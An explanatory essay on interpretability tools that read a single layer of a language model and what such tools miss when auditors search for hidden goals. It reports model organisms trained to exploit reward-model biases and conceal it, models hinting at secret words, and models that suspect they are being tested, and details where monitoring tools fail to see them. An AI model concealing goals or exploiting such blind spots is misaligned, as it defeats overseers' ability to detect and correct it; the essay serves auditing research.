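# What interpretability tools miss when they read only one layer of a model

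## Layers, activations and the tools that read them

An auditor who suspects that a language model has a hidden goal may run a tool that reads one of the model's layers and find no sign of the goal in the output. The goal may not exist, which would be good news. But it may instead exist in a layer the tool doesn't read, or the tool may read the relevant numbers and still leave the goal out of its output. The auditor can't distinguish these cases from the output alone.

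Tools that read a model's activations belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, and AI companies now use them on their products. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced one such tool, describes its use in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Many of the public tools read a single layer, and the information available to them depends on how the model passes information from layer to layer.

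### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream:

h_{l+1}(t) = h_l(t) + F(h_l(1..t))

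The index l counts layers from the bottom up, and t counts token positions from the start of the text. The activation h_l(t) is the model's vector at position t after layer l. F is the computation done by the next layer, and each layer has its own weights. Its input covers positions 1 to t because a layer can't use later tokens.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, numbers them from 0 to 79. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations in the residual stream, one for each token at each layer. A tool for one layer can read 1,000 of them.

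The plus sign in the formula means that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so whatever layer 10 wrote is still in the sum at layer 40, unless a layer in between cancelled it. A tool that reads layer 40 therefore has some access to what earlier layers wrote. That access may be poor, because thirty more layers have written into a vector of the same length, and any of them may have re-encoded the older content in a form the tool has not learned to read. The tool has no access to what later layers add. For example, the model has not yet computed layer 60's addition at a position when it reaches layer 40.

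### What a probe, an SAE and an NLA put out

The simplest reader is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict one property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w · h_l(t) + b)

The researcher supplies labelled examples, such as activations from true and false statements, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the scores separate the two groups. Sood points out in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* that a probe answers only a query chosen in advance, so researchers can use it to confirm a hypothesis but not to propose one. A low score is a result for that one query only.

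A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no query. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the reasoning behind it. On the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and a single number in the vector takes part in many of them. The SAE tries to pull them apart by rewriting the activation as a sum:

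h_l(t) ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_n·d_n

Each d_i is a learned direction, or feature, and f_i is its strength. There are many features, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one activation, so the output is a short list of active features. The features have no labels at first, because training rewards only the accuracy of the sum. A person or another model has to label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. An SAE gives no sign of a hidden goal when no active feature has a label that suggests one.

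The natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces prose instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced it in May 2026. The NLA is a kind of explainer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Given one activation, it writes four or five short passages about what the vector contains. Silence here means that the passages never mention the subject. The passages also make false claims, which is a separate problem. An auditor can read them without labelling anything or knowing in advance what to ask, which makes the NLA attractive for open-ended audits. However, its design and cost tie it to a single layer more tightly than the other tools.

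### Training an NLA

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target model, the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into text. The reconstructor (AR) sees only that text and tries to produce the original activation from it. Training makes the round trip as accurate as possible by minimizing

loss = E ||h_l − AR(AV(h_l))||²

that is, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, averaged over activations from a large body of text. The usual progress measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

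FVE = 1 − loss / E ||h_l − mean(h_l)||²

The denominator is the error of a baseline system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation. That system has an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. An NLA with an FVE of 0.75 makes a quarter of the baseline system's error. The Claude NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. As Šekrst and Geld stress, FVE compares vectors with vectors and does not check whether the sentences in the text are true.

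No term requires the text to be readable, either. Its readability comes from how training starts. A fresh copy of the target model has never received a layer-l activation where a word would normally go, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it writes nonsense when given one. They therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text so far as the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage alone typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4.

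Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. For each activation in the open-model NLAs, the verbalizer writes a group of candidate texts, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and training makes the texts with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to match the true activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. Some early runs without a warm start drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

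The choice of layer determines the depth of the reconstructor, which is the target model cut off after its first l layers, with a learned linear map and offset at the end. The reconstructor reads the description with the same layers that produced the activation, so a reconstructor for layer 10 is shallower than one for layer 20. Truncation also makes the reconstructor smaller than the verbalizer. For Llama-3.3-70B, kitft's *NLA Models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a verbalizer with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion.

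The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model and can take any vector with the right number of dimensions, but it is trained only on vectors from one layer. Before inserting each vector, the developers rescale it to a fixed norm, which they set near the 75th percentile of activation norms at that layer. They report that the verbalizer is sensitive to this value.

An NLA made for one layer fails less badly on other layers than its design might suggest. A small independent replication tried a layer-20 NLA at other depths of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. FriendliAI's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives the results as cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true vectors, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The score was 0.692 at layer 20, between 0.60 and 0.67 at layers 15 to 19, between 0.52 and 0.57 at layers 10 to 14, and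 0.215 at layer 27, the last. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, probably an account of the same experiment, adds that the descriptions beat a shuffled baseline from layer 10 to layer 25, so they carried information about the particular text and not just about the general shape of that layer's activations.

Some of this transfer occurs because layers 19 and 20 of the residual stream differ by one addition, so a description that fits one will mostly fit the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an off-layer verbalizer would describe something that is present at layer 12 but gone by layer 20, which is the case that matters to the auditor.

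### The price of one more layer

A verbalizer needs a separate training run for each layer to reach its full accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for one NLA on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took 1.5 days on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours for one layer of a mid-sized model, or 5,760 for ten layers, not counting the warm start.

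Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and its developers consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. Covering a transcript of that length at one layer would take about five million generated tokens, and covering it at ten layers would take fifty million. Probes and SAEs need far less compute because they read an activation with a few simple operations and generate no text.

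Cost is a weaker explanation for small models. The Qwen2.5-7B replication took nine and a half hours on one H100 and cost about $25. It used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise frozen model. Its warm start reused descriptions from the earlier kitft release, so someone else had already paid part of the real cost. Even so, at $25 a layer, all 28 layers would cost $700. Nobody seems to have published such a set, probably as much because of habit as cost. Developers pick a layer that works, and later users work with the layer that is available.

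Reusing tools across versions of a model strengthens the habit of reading only one layer. Auditors often face a fine-tuned copy, a model that has been trained further after its release. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit, and tests reusing the old one. The test used twelve model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. Each hinted at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. Verbalizers made for the original models, applied unchanged, stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully. An NLA trained once can therefore be used on a whole family of models, but always at the layer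 its makers chose.

### Which layers the released tools read

The NLAs that Anthropic's researchers trained on open models are available under the kitft account. Independent developers have since released others, made with smaller budgets and sometimes with only part of the training.

| Target model | Layer read | Released by | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | kitft | warm start and reinforcement learning |
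| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | kitft | warm start and reinforcement learning |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | kitft | warm start and reinforcement learning |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | kitft | warm start and reinforcement learning |

Among the independent uploads, ceselder's *nanoNLA* offers a verbalizer for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B that has gone through only the warm start. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* provides a fully trained pair for layer 42 of that model, whose FVE rose from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps of reinforcement learning. The pair in ceselder's *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA* has a 21-layer reconstructor, so it reads layer 20, counting from zero. Unlike the others, anicka's *NLA Activation Verbalizer* for Qwen2.5-7B uses one adapter for all 28 layers, with the activation's depth stated in the prompt. It has had only supervised training.

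The numbers in the table refer to layer outputs. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* specifies the residual stream as it leaves block 20. If layers are counted from zero, as on Neuronpedia, the Qwen NLA reads the stream after 21 of 28 layers (three quarters of the way up) and the Llama NLA after 54 of 80 (about two thirds). Anthropic also trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at about two-thirds depth, a common choice based on the view that a model's abstract content is richest there. Šekrst and Geld object that this does not examine what the model encodes at other depths.

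The accuracy figures on the model cards do not answer that objection. kitft reports an FVE of 0.752 for the Qwen NLA and, in *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, 0.763 for the larger Gemma one, both on the mixture of chat and web text used in training. A high value means that the tool rebuilds activations from layer 20 or layer 41 well, but it has no bearing on layer 10.

Many SAE releases also cover only one layer of a model. The interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and the version of the 70B SAE hosted on Neuronpedia reads the residual stream after layer 50. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced eight more SAEs on Neuronpedia, each for one middle layer of one model, such as layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and layer 32 of Olmo 3 32B.

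Google DeepMind's SAE suite for the Gemma 3 models has an SAE at every layer of every model up to 27 billion parameters. It covers the residual stream and, separately, the outputs of the two kinds of component inside each layer. The SAEs trained on the base models also come with versions adapted to the chat models. Training an SAE is a far smaller job than training a pair of language models, so a release on this scale is feasible, at least for a large company.

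How much an auditor can check therefore depends heavily on the model. On Gemma-3-27B, an auditor whose NLA finds nothing at layer 41 can still use SAEs to check all the other layers. On Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire's SAE reads layer 50 and the kitft NLA reads layer 53. If both find nothing, the auditor has the same result from two kinds of tool at nearly the same depth, but neither has directly read the fifty layers below.

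## The case that one well-chosen layer is enough

On one view, it hardly matters that the tools for Llama-3.3-70B don't read the lower layers. Whatever those layers compute has to pass through layer 53 to reach the output, so a good enough tool reading layer 53 can access it. Part of this view follows from the architecture, and the rest depends on experiments.

### Everything passes through layer l

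The formula for the residual stream makes h_{l+1}(t) a function of the layer-l activations at positions 1 to t. One layer further up, h_{l+2}(t) is a function of h_{l+1}(1..t), and each of those vectors depends only on layer-l activations at position t or earlier. Repeating the substitution up to the top of the model gives

output(t) = G_l(h_l(1..t))

where G_l stands for all the layers above l, plus the final step that turns the last activation into probabilities for the next token. Apart from the fixed weights, nothing else enters. In the language of graph theory the layer-l activations form a cut: without them, no path leads from the text to the output.

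Suppose layer 5 encodes that the user is probably a tester, and this makes the model's answer at position t more cautious. Changing that information at layer 5 would then change the output. But according to the formula, the output can change only if at least one layer-53 activation at positions 1 to t also changes. The information, or something that depends on it, must therefore be present at layer 53 in some form. This holds even with attention, because layer 54 uses the layer-53 activations of earlier tokens when it attends to them.

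### Information about the text cannot grow with depth

Information theory supplies a second argument. Let X be a randomly drawn text and H_l the layer-l activations at all its positions. H_{l+1} depends on X only through H_l, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(X; H_{l+1}) ≤ I(X; H_l)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Over all positions together, a later layer can't have more information about the input than an earlier one, and may have less. The same holds for any property of the input, such as its language.

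The vector at a single position can gain information about the text from layer to layer. Before the first layer, it represents little more than the token at that position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens. This is a good reason to apply a tool that describes one vector at a time, such as an NLA, well above the first layer.

The inequality still permits losses between the bottom and layer 53. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that there are none under standard conditions. They show that the set of weights for which two different prompts produce the same final activation at the last token has measure zero. Randomly drawn starting weights have probability zero of falling in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move them there. The result extends to the full set of activations at any layer, because two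 prompts with identical activations at layer l would also have identical final ones. In about five billion comparisons, the researchers found no two prompts with the same last-token activation at any layer.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from one layer. Starting at the first position, it runs the model up to layer l on candidate tokens and keeps the token whose activation matches the observed one. It then does the same for each later position in turn. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. They conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing".

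This is the strongest case for reading one layer, but it gives an auditor less than it seems to. She already has the prompt and needs to know how the model interpreted it, whereas the algorithm only compares activations to find a match. The differences between activations can be very small. The closest pair of last-token activations at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, which is enough for uniqueness but probably useless to a probe. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which addresses the same inversion problem, distinguishes the existence of a single correct answer, which the activations guarantee, from the difficulty of computing it efficiently.

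The gap between information being present and being usable by a tool is wider for a conclusion than for a prompt. Whether the model will come to treat a text as a test depends only on the text and the weights. In the information-theoretic sense, that conclusion is therefore already in the lowest layer's activations, before the model has computed it. An auditor can't use this sense of information to choose which layer to read. She needs a layer where the content has a form her tool can use, and neither the cut nor the inequality guarantees one.

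### Limits of the guarantee

The cut spans layer 53 at all positions, so reading that layer at one token, or even across the whole prompt, is not enough. When the model processes token t+1, its layer 6 attends directly to the layer-5 activation at position t. Content can therefore move to the next token without reaching layer 53 at position t. If it affects the answer, it has to pass through layer 53 at some position, but that may be at a token the model generates much later.

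Auditors rarely run compute-heavy tools on every token. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they ran their NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. On one evaluation, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than a grader who read the model's text. The researchers attributed this mainly to sampling, since the model's remarks about a test took up a small part of several thousand tokens.

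A single layer may also fail to show why a model produced its output, because only what suffices to produce that output has to survive to layer l. A model might refuse a request because the request is dangerous or because it looks like a test. If the layers above 53 need only the decision to refuse, that decision may be easy to read at layer 53, while the reason remains only in the weak sense that the whole text does. A lasting motive is probably more likely to stay readable than a momentary one, because it continues to shape what the model writes, but the cut does not guarantee this.

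Finally, the argument doesn't cover what the model computes above the layer being read. If a conclusion first forms at layer 60, later tokens can attend to it from layer 61 onward, so it never has to appear in a lower layer. Layer 53 contains everything from which the model derives the conclusion, but a faithful description of layer 53 wouldn't be expected to mention it. Reading a higher layer reduces this problem but makes it more likely that the reasons for a conclusion are lost.

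### How much neighbouring layers share

Reading a single layer can be useful in practice because the residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between activations at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average, and found that it rose with model size. This is encouraging for reading one layer of a large model, although they worked mainly with the small open Pythia models.

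Distant layers can differ a lot even when adjacent layers are similar. If each layer had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the one below, and the changes were unrelated to one another, two layers twenty apart would have a similarity of only about 0.36. Lawson and colleagues also trained a single SAE on all layers at once and expected its features to become active at some layer and stay active, but for a given token, many features were active at only one layer.

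The replication that tried a layer-20 NLA on every layer of Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to a direct test with an explainer. Its developer trained both parts of the NLA only on layer-20 activations, taken from 100,000 web documents, and tested them on 2,000 texts from the web, Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit. From layer 10 to layer 25, the right activation was among the top ten matches for the rebuilt vector, out of 500 activations from the same layer, more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The NLA's descriptions beat descriptions of other texts at every layer except 0, 1 and 27. Rescaling the activations to layer 20's typical length made almost no difference, so the drop in accuracy away from layer 20 comes from a change in the activations' direction.

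The developer concluded that a few NLAs spaced through a model could cover all of it. This is reasonable, but it supports using one tool on many layers more than it supports reading only one layer, since the tool received layer-12 activations when it described layer 12. The scores for layers other than 20 are also hard to interpret, because the reconstructor had learned to produce only layer-20 vectors.

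### Tools that succeed at one layer

The practical case rests mostly on probes. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models. The main dataset was 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with a system prompt calling for an honest answer and once with a prompt calling for a false one. The probes read the last token of the response. Kumar chose the best layer from the upper 70% of each model to keep traces of the system prompt from dominating, and separately estimated the peak over all layers by resampling the data.

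| Model | Best layer | AUROC | 95% interval for the peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 26 | 0.999 | 7 to 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 1 to 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 of 48 | 0.999 | 18 to 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 9 to 61 |

The column of intervals is more useful because it shows that the peak on the 27B model could be at almost any layer. This suggests that many layers would have worked about equally well. Kumar also cites a 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.999.

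When the Gemma probes failed, switching layers didn't help. A probe trained on the instructed lies of the 27B model scored 0.147 on a dataset in which the model contradicted its apparent beliefs. Moving probes to the layer that suited the new data lowered the transfer scores by 0.028 on average. Probes for the 27B model also dropped to chance when the model answered in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk or slang. Adding four styles to the training data raised the AUROC on four other styles to 0.983.

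However, these probes may just have been detecting an instruction to deceive, which was in the text. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer, and the probes scored those examples as high as the real lies. Such an instruction would probably be readable at many layers, but a hidden goal that no prompt mentions could be readable at far fewer.

A single layer can also be enough to detect factual errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. In all twelve combinations, the probe at its best layer beat the best method based on sampling several answers by at least 0.367 AUROC. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the result by no more than 0.01, so a linear probe was enough to read the signal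 at that layer. The paper reports that the best layer is in the second half of the network, although for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset it is near layer 14 of 32, slightly before the middle.

Results on Llama-3.3-70B show how much the choice of layer can matter. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports most of its results at layer 40, the model's midpoint. Its best detector, built by contrasting the model's activations under different personas, averaged 0.899 over five datasets. A probe made with an existing benchmark's recipe averaged 0.778 at the same layer, and the benchmark's own layer-20 probe averaged 0.682. On one dataset, a probe made with that recipe scored 0.936 at layer 40 but 0.109 at layer 20, where it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

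Layer 20 can hold the information despite its score of 0.109, because reversing the probe's sign would turn the score into 0.891. But an auditor has no labelled lies from the model under audit, so they wouldn't know that the sign was wrong. The auditor would have seen nothing at either layer, since even the layer-40 probe, which scored 0.936, flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

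Researchers picked the layers for these scores after seeing the results, whereas an auditor has to pick one beforehand. The exception is the persona work, which used a fixed layer, layer 40, for its main comparisons.

NLAs have also had successes at a single layer, though their task is harder because their output must mention a subject without a question that prompts it. In the search for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4%, the rate on ordinary coding sessions, as the approximate noise level.

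### Why two-thirds of the way through

Anthropic's researchers often read a layer about two-thirds of the way up, for reasons that come from several experiments. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes one in which the researchers added a vector for a concept, such as text in capitals, to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the right layer and strength, it noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and a layer about two-thirds of the way through generally worked best. This is evidence about where adding a vector changes what the model reports, and a tool that only reads activations might do better at another layer. In the same paper, the model's ability to recognize words that someone else had put into its answer was most sensitive at an earlier layer.

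Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give a reason more relevant to an auditor. They found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, layers around two-thirds of the way through the model represent the emotion that is about to influence its next words, while earlier layers represent the emotional tone of the phrase it is reading. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the NLA work, explains that the chosen layer is deep enough for the stream to carry meaning but shallow enough that it has not yet collapsed, presumably into a prediction of the next token. This matches the trade-off between reading too late, when reasons have been lost, and reading too early, before later conclusions have formed, but it doesn't explain why two-thirds is a better choice than, say, one half.

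There is little independent evidence for the exact fraction. Kumar tested a "two-thirds rule" that Boxo and colleagues had proposed in 2025 after finding that deception probes on Qwen models peaked near that depth. All four Gemma intervals were compatible with the rule, but they were wide enough to fit most other rules too. Anthropic's own team departs from the convention when it has reason to. The hidden motive of one model organism did not show up in NLAs at two-thirds depth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just below the midpoint, where earlier work had located a relevant feature.

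## The case that what matters can sit at another depth

On the opposing view, a model can represent something important at one depth and leave no readable sign of it at another. The best evidence for this view is the model organism whose motive did not show up at two-thirds depth. A tool that reads the wrong depth has a coverage gap, because the model represents the content outside the activations the tool reads. The cut argument allows for this. It guarantees that whatever influences the answer from earlier layers has some effect at layer 53, but not that the effect resembles its cause.

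### How content can be missing from the layer a tool reads

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps by which Claude Haiku 3.5 gets from a prompt to an answer. The paths usually began with features for words and other simple properties of the input, passed through more abstract features and ended with features that promote particular output tokens. A tool that reads a lower layer may therefore miss the abstract content because it hasn't formed yet, and one that reads a layer near the top may miss it because the model has already finished using it.

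A model can use content and then erase it by subtracting its vector. The short-lived features in the all-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues are indirect evidence of this. The layer at which such a feature was active could differ from token to token, so reading any one layer would sometimes miss it. But a feature can stop being active without the content being erased. The model may have moved the content to a new direction, which this SAE would represent with a different feature.

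A change of direction between layers is mainly a risk for auditors who train a tool at one layer and use it at another. Suppose a model marks a text as a test by adding a vector v at layer 10, and by layer 30 has replaced v with a vector w at right angles to it. A probe trained at layer 10 would do no better than chance at layer 30, while a probe trained at layer 30 could be perfect. A tool trained at layer 30 can learn w, so if it doesn't, the fault is in the tool rather than the change of direction.

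Content can also be spread over several layers. If ten layers each add a tenth of the evidence that a conversation is a test, a tool that reads halfway through them gets half the signal. Reading after the last of the ten would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show how layers relate to each other, such as whether the model leaned towards one answer and then switched to another, because a single layer provides only one side of the comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers.

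Even at the right depth, a tool may read the wrong token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations for the token where it gave the answer referred to deception, but those for the tokens before it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information on line breaks and punctuation. When Haiku 3.5 writes a couplet, for instance, it can represent candidate rhymes on the line break before the second line, and changing the features for those rhymes affected the rhyme only when the change was made at that token.

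The organisms that hint at a secret word show roughly how often a tool misses content because of the position it reads. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, explanations named another organism's word at no more than 2.8% of positions, so a mention is good evidence, but most positions don't reveal the word. The lowest rate for the right word was 14%. At that rate, an auditor who read ten random positions would miss the word about 22% of the time. Ten neighbouring positions would probably be worse, since mentions are likely to cluster.

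The best depth to read can also depend on the token's position. In the computations that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the last token often had relevant features at every depth, while earlier tokens had them only in the lower layers. They infer that the model moves information from earlier tokens to the last position in the lower layers, then does much of the remaining computation at that position. If so, a tool that reads an earlier token two-thirds of the way up the model may read an activation that has little effect on the next word.

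### Two bits and their XOR

A model may keep the result of a computation and discard the inputs, and a small example makes clear how completely this can defeat a tool. Let a prompt specify two bits, a and b. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model has to answer with a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. At layer 10 it represents the bits along two separate directions:

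h_10 = a·v_a + b·v_b

By layer 20 it has worked out the answer, written it along a third direction and cancelled the bits:

h_20 = h_10 − a·v_a − b·v_b + (a XOR b)·v_x = (a XOR b)·v_x

If a XOR b is 0, the bits are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. If it is 1, exactly one of them is 1, and it is equally likely to be either. So a is 1 half the time in both cases, and layer 20 contains no information about it. The best linear probes would have these accuracies:

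| What the probe predicts | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 50% |
| b | 100% | 50% |
| a XOR b | 75% | 100% |

Yet a helped determine every answer. If a researcher flipped a at layer 10 and left b alone, the answer would change every time. A more powerful reader still couldn't guess a from layer 20 with better than 50% accuracy, because layer 20 contains no information about a. This is consistent with the cut argument, since layer 20 contains everything the model needs to answer. An auditor can predict the answer from layer 20 but has to read an earlier layer to learn what produced it.

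A tool that reads only layer 10 can also miss the answer. It is already implicit there, but no straight line separates the two cases where the bits match from the two where they differ. The best line gets three of the four right, which explains the 75% accuracy. A small neural network could get all four.

XOR is an extreme case, and the results of most computations preserve more information about their inputs. The model that refuses a request if it is dangerous or looks like a test is one example. If these two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, and a later layer contains only the decision, a probe for "looks like a test" on that layer would be right 75% of the time. It would always be right when the model complies, and right two-thirds of the time when it refuses. That is better than guessing, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine why the model refused a particular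 request.

Real models also erase information less completely than the formula does. Nikolaou and colleagues' uniqueness result implies that prompts with different values of *a* would almost certainly leave different activations at layer 20. The difference could be too small for a practical tool to detect, which would leave an auditor in much the same position as in the example. A copy of *a* might also survive at another token, but the auditor would have to know where to look.

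### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found, in a real model, a computation with an intermediate step. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Austin". It could be doing this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized the completion from similar sentences.

To find out, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It approximates the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time, replacing the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret. The version for Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features. The researchers used these features to build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activated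 features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote saying a capital. The Texas and say-a-capital features together activated features that promote saying "Austin".

Because the graph describes an approximation, the researchers tested it on the model itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital produced completions that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had identified from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

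Texas is therefore a real step toward the answer, even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. An auditor reading the transcript would have to guess it, and a single-layer tool could report it only at a layer where the model represents it in a form the tool can read.

This example is weaker than the XOR one in one respect, because the interventions show that the model uses Texas but not that Texas disappears afterwards. The Texas features promote "Austin" directly as well as through the features for saying "Austin", so some of what they write to the residual stream probably stays there through many later layers. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The example is also one of the method's successes, and the researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

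### The organism that exploited reward-model biases

The strongest case involves the kind of motive an auditor would look for. Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. They began by adding synthetic documents to its pretraining text. The documents discussed an invented study by Oxford researchers, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor.

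Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this. It also became more likely to act on the remaining ones, for example by adding a rhyme about the poem after a requested poem. Nobody had trained it to act on these, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models. To win the auditing game built around this model, an auditor has to find not just the odd behaviours, which are symptoms, but the model's knowledge that they exploit reward-model biases.

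Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on this organism at a layer just before the midpoint, using general text that contained none of the invented documents. They gave the organism nine prompts, ranging from a question about its hidden goal to a request for an omelette recipe, and read the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. As the NLA's training progressed, reward-model terms generally appeared more often in its explanations, and the Oxford study appeared by name in some of them.

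NLAs that read the same organism two-thirds of the way up often mentioned specific biases but did not surface those terms. This fits the idea that a deeper layer can keep a consequence after losing its cause. In this case, both layers would represent the chocolate bias, but only the middle layer would represent the belief that connects it to the other biases. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar advantage lower down in six other organisms, where early layers revealed the secret word more reliably.

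The concept that the deeper NLAs missed had a large effect on what the organism did. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for the biases described in the invented study. It was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, whatever their subject, but on only one of them without that format. They also found several related features, and suppressing the group lowered the probability of starting the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. In answers to a question about law schools, the share telling the user to call 911 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share urging the user to vote fell from 56% to zero.

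With chocolate, by contrast, most of the influence came from paths that bypassed the reward-model features, apparently because training had taught the habit directly. Suppressing those features still changed the organism's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. A description that mentions only chocolate is therefore incomplete for recipes, but leaving out the reward-model features would be much more misleading when explaining why the organism adds rhymes to poems.

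What happens to the concept between the two depths is less certain. The model may erase it, or re-encode it in a form that an NLA can't easily put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues found no reward-model-bias features at later layers, which is useful agreement from a different kind of tool. But a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every layer above the one it reads, so a concept can persist without a new feature higher up. The missing features are therefore better evidence that the model does little new work on the concept at later layers than that the concept is gone.

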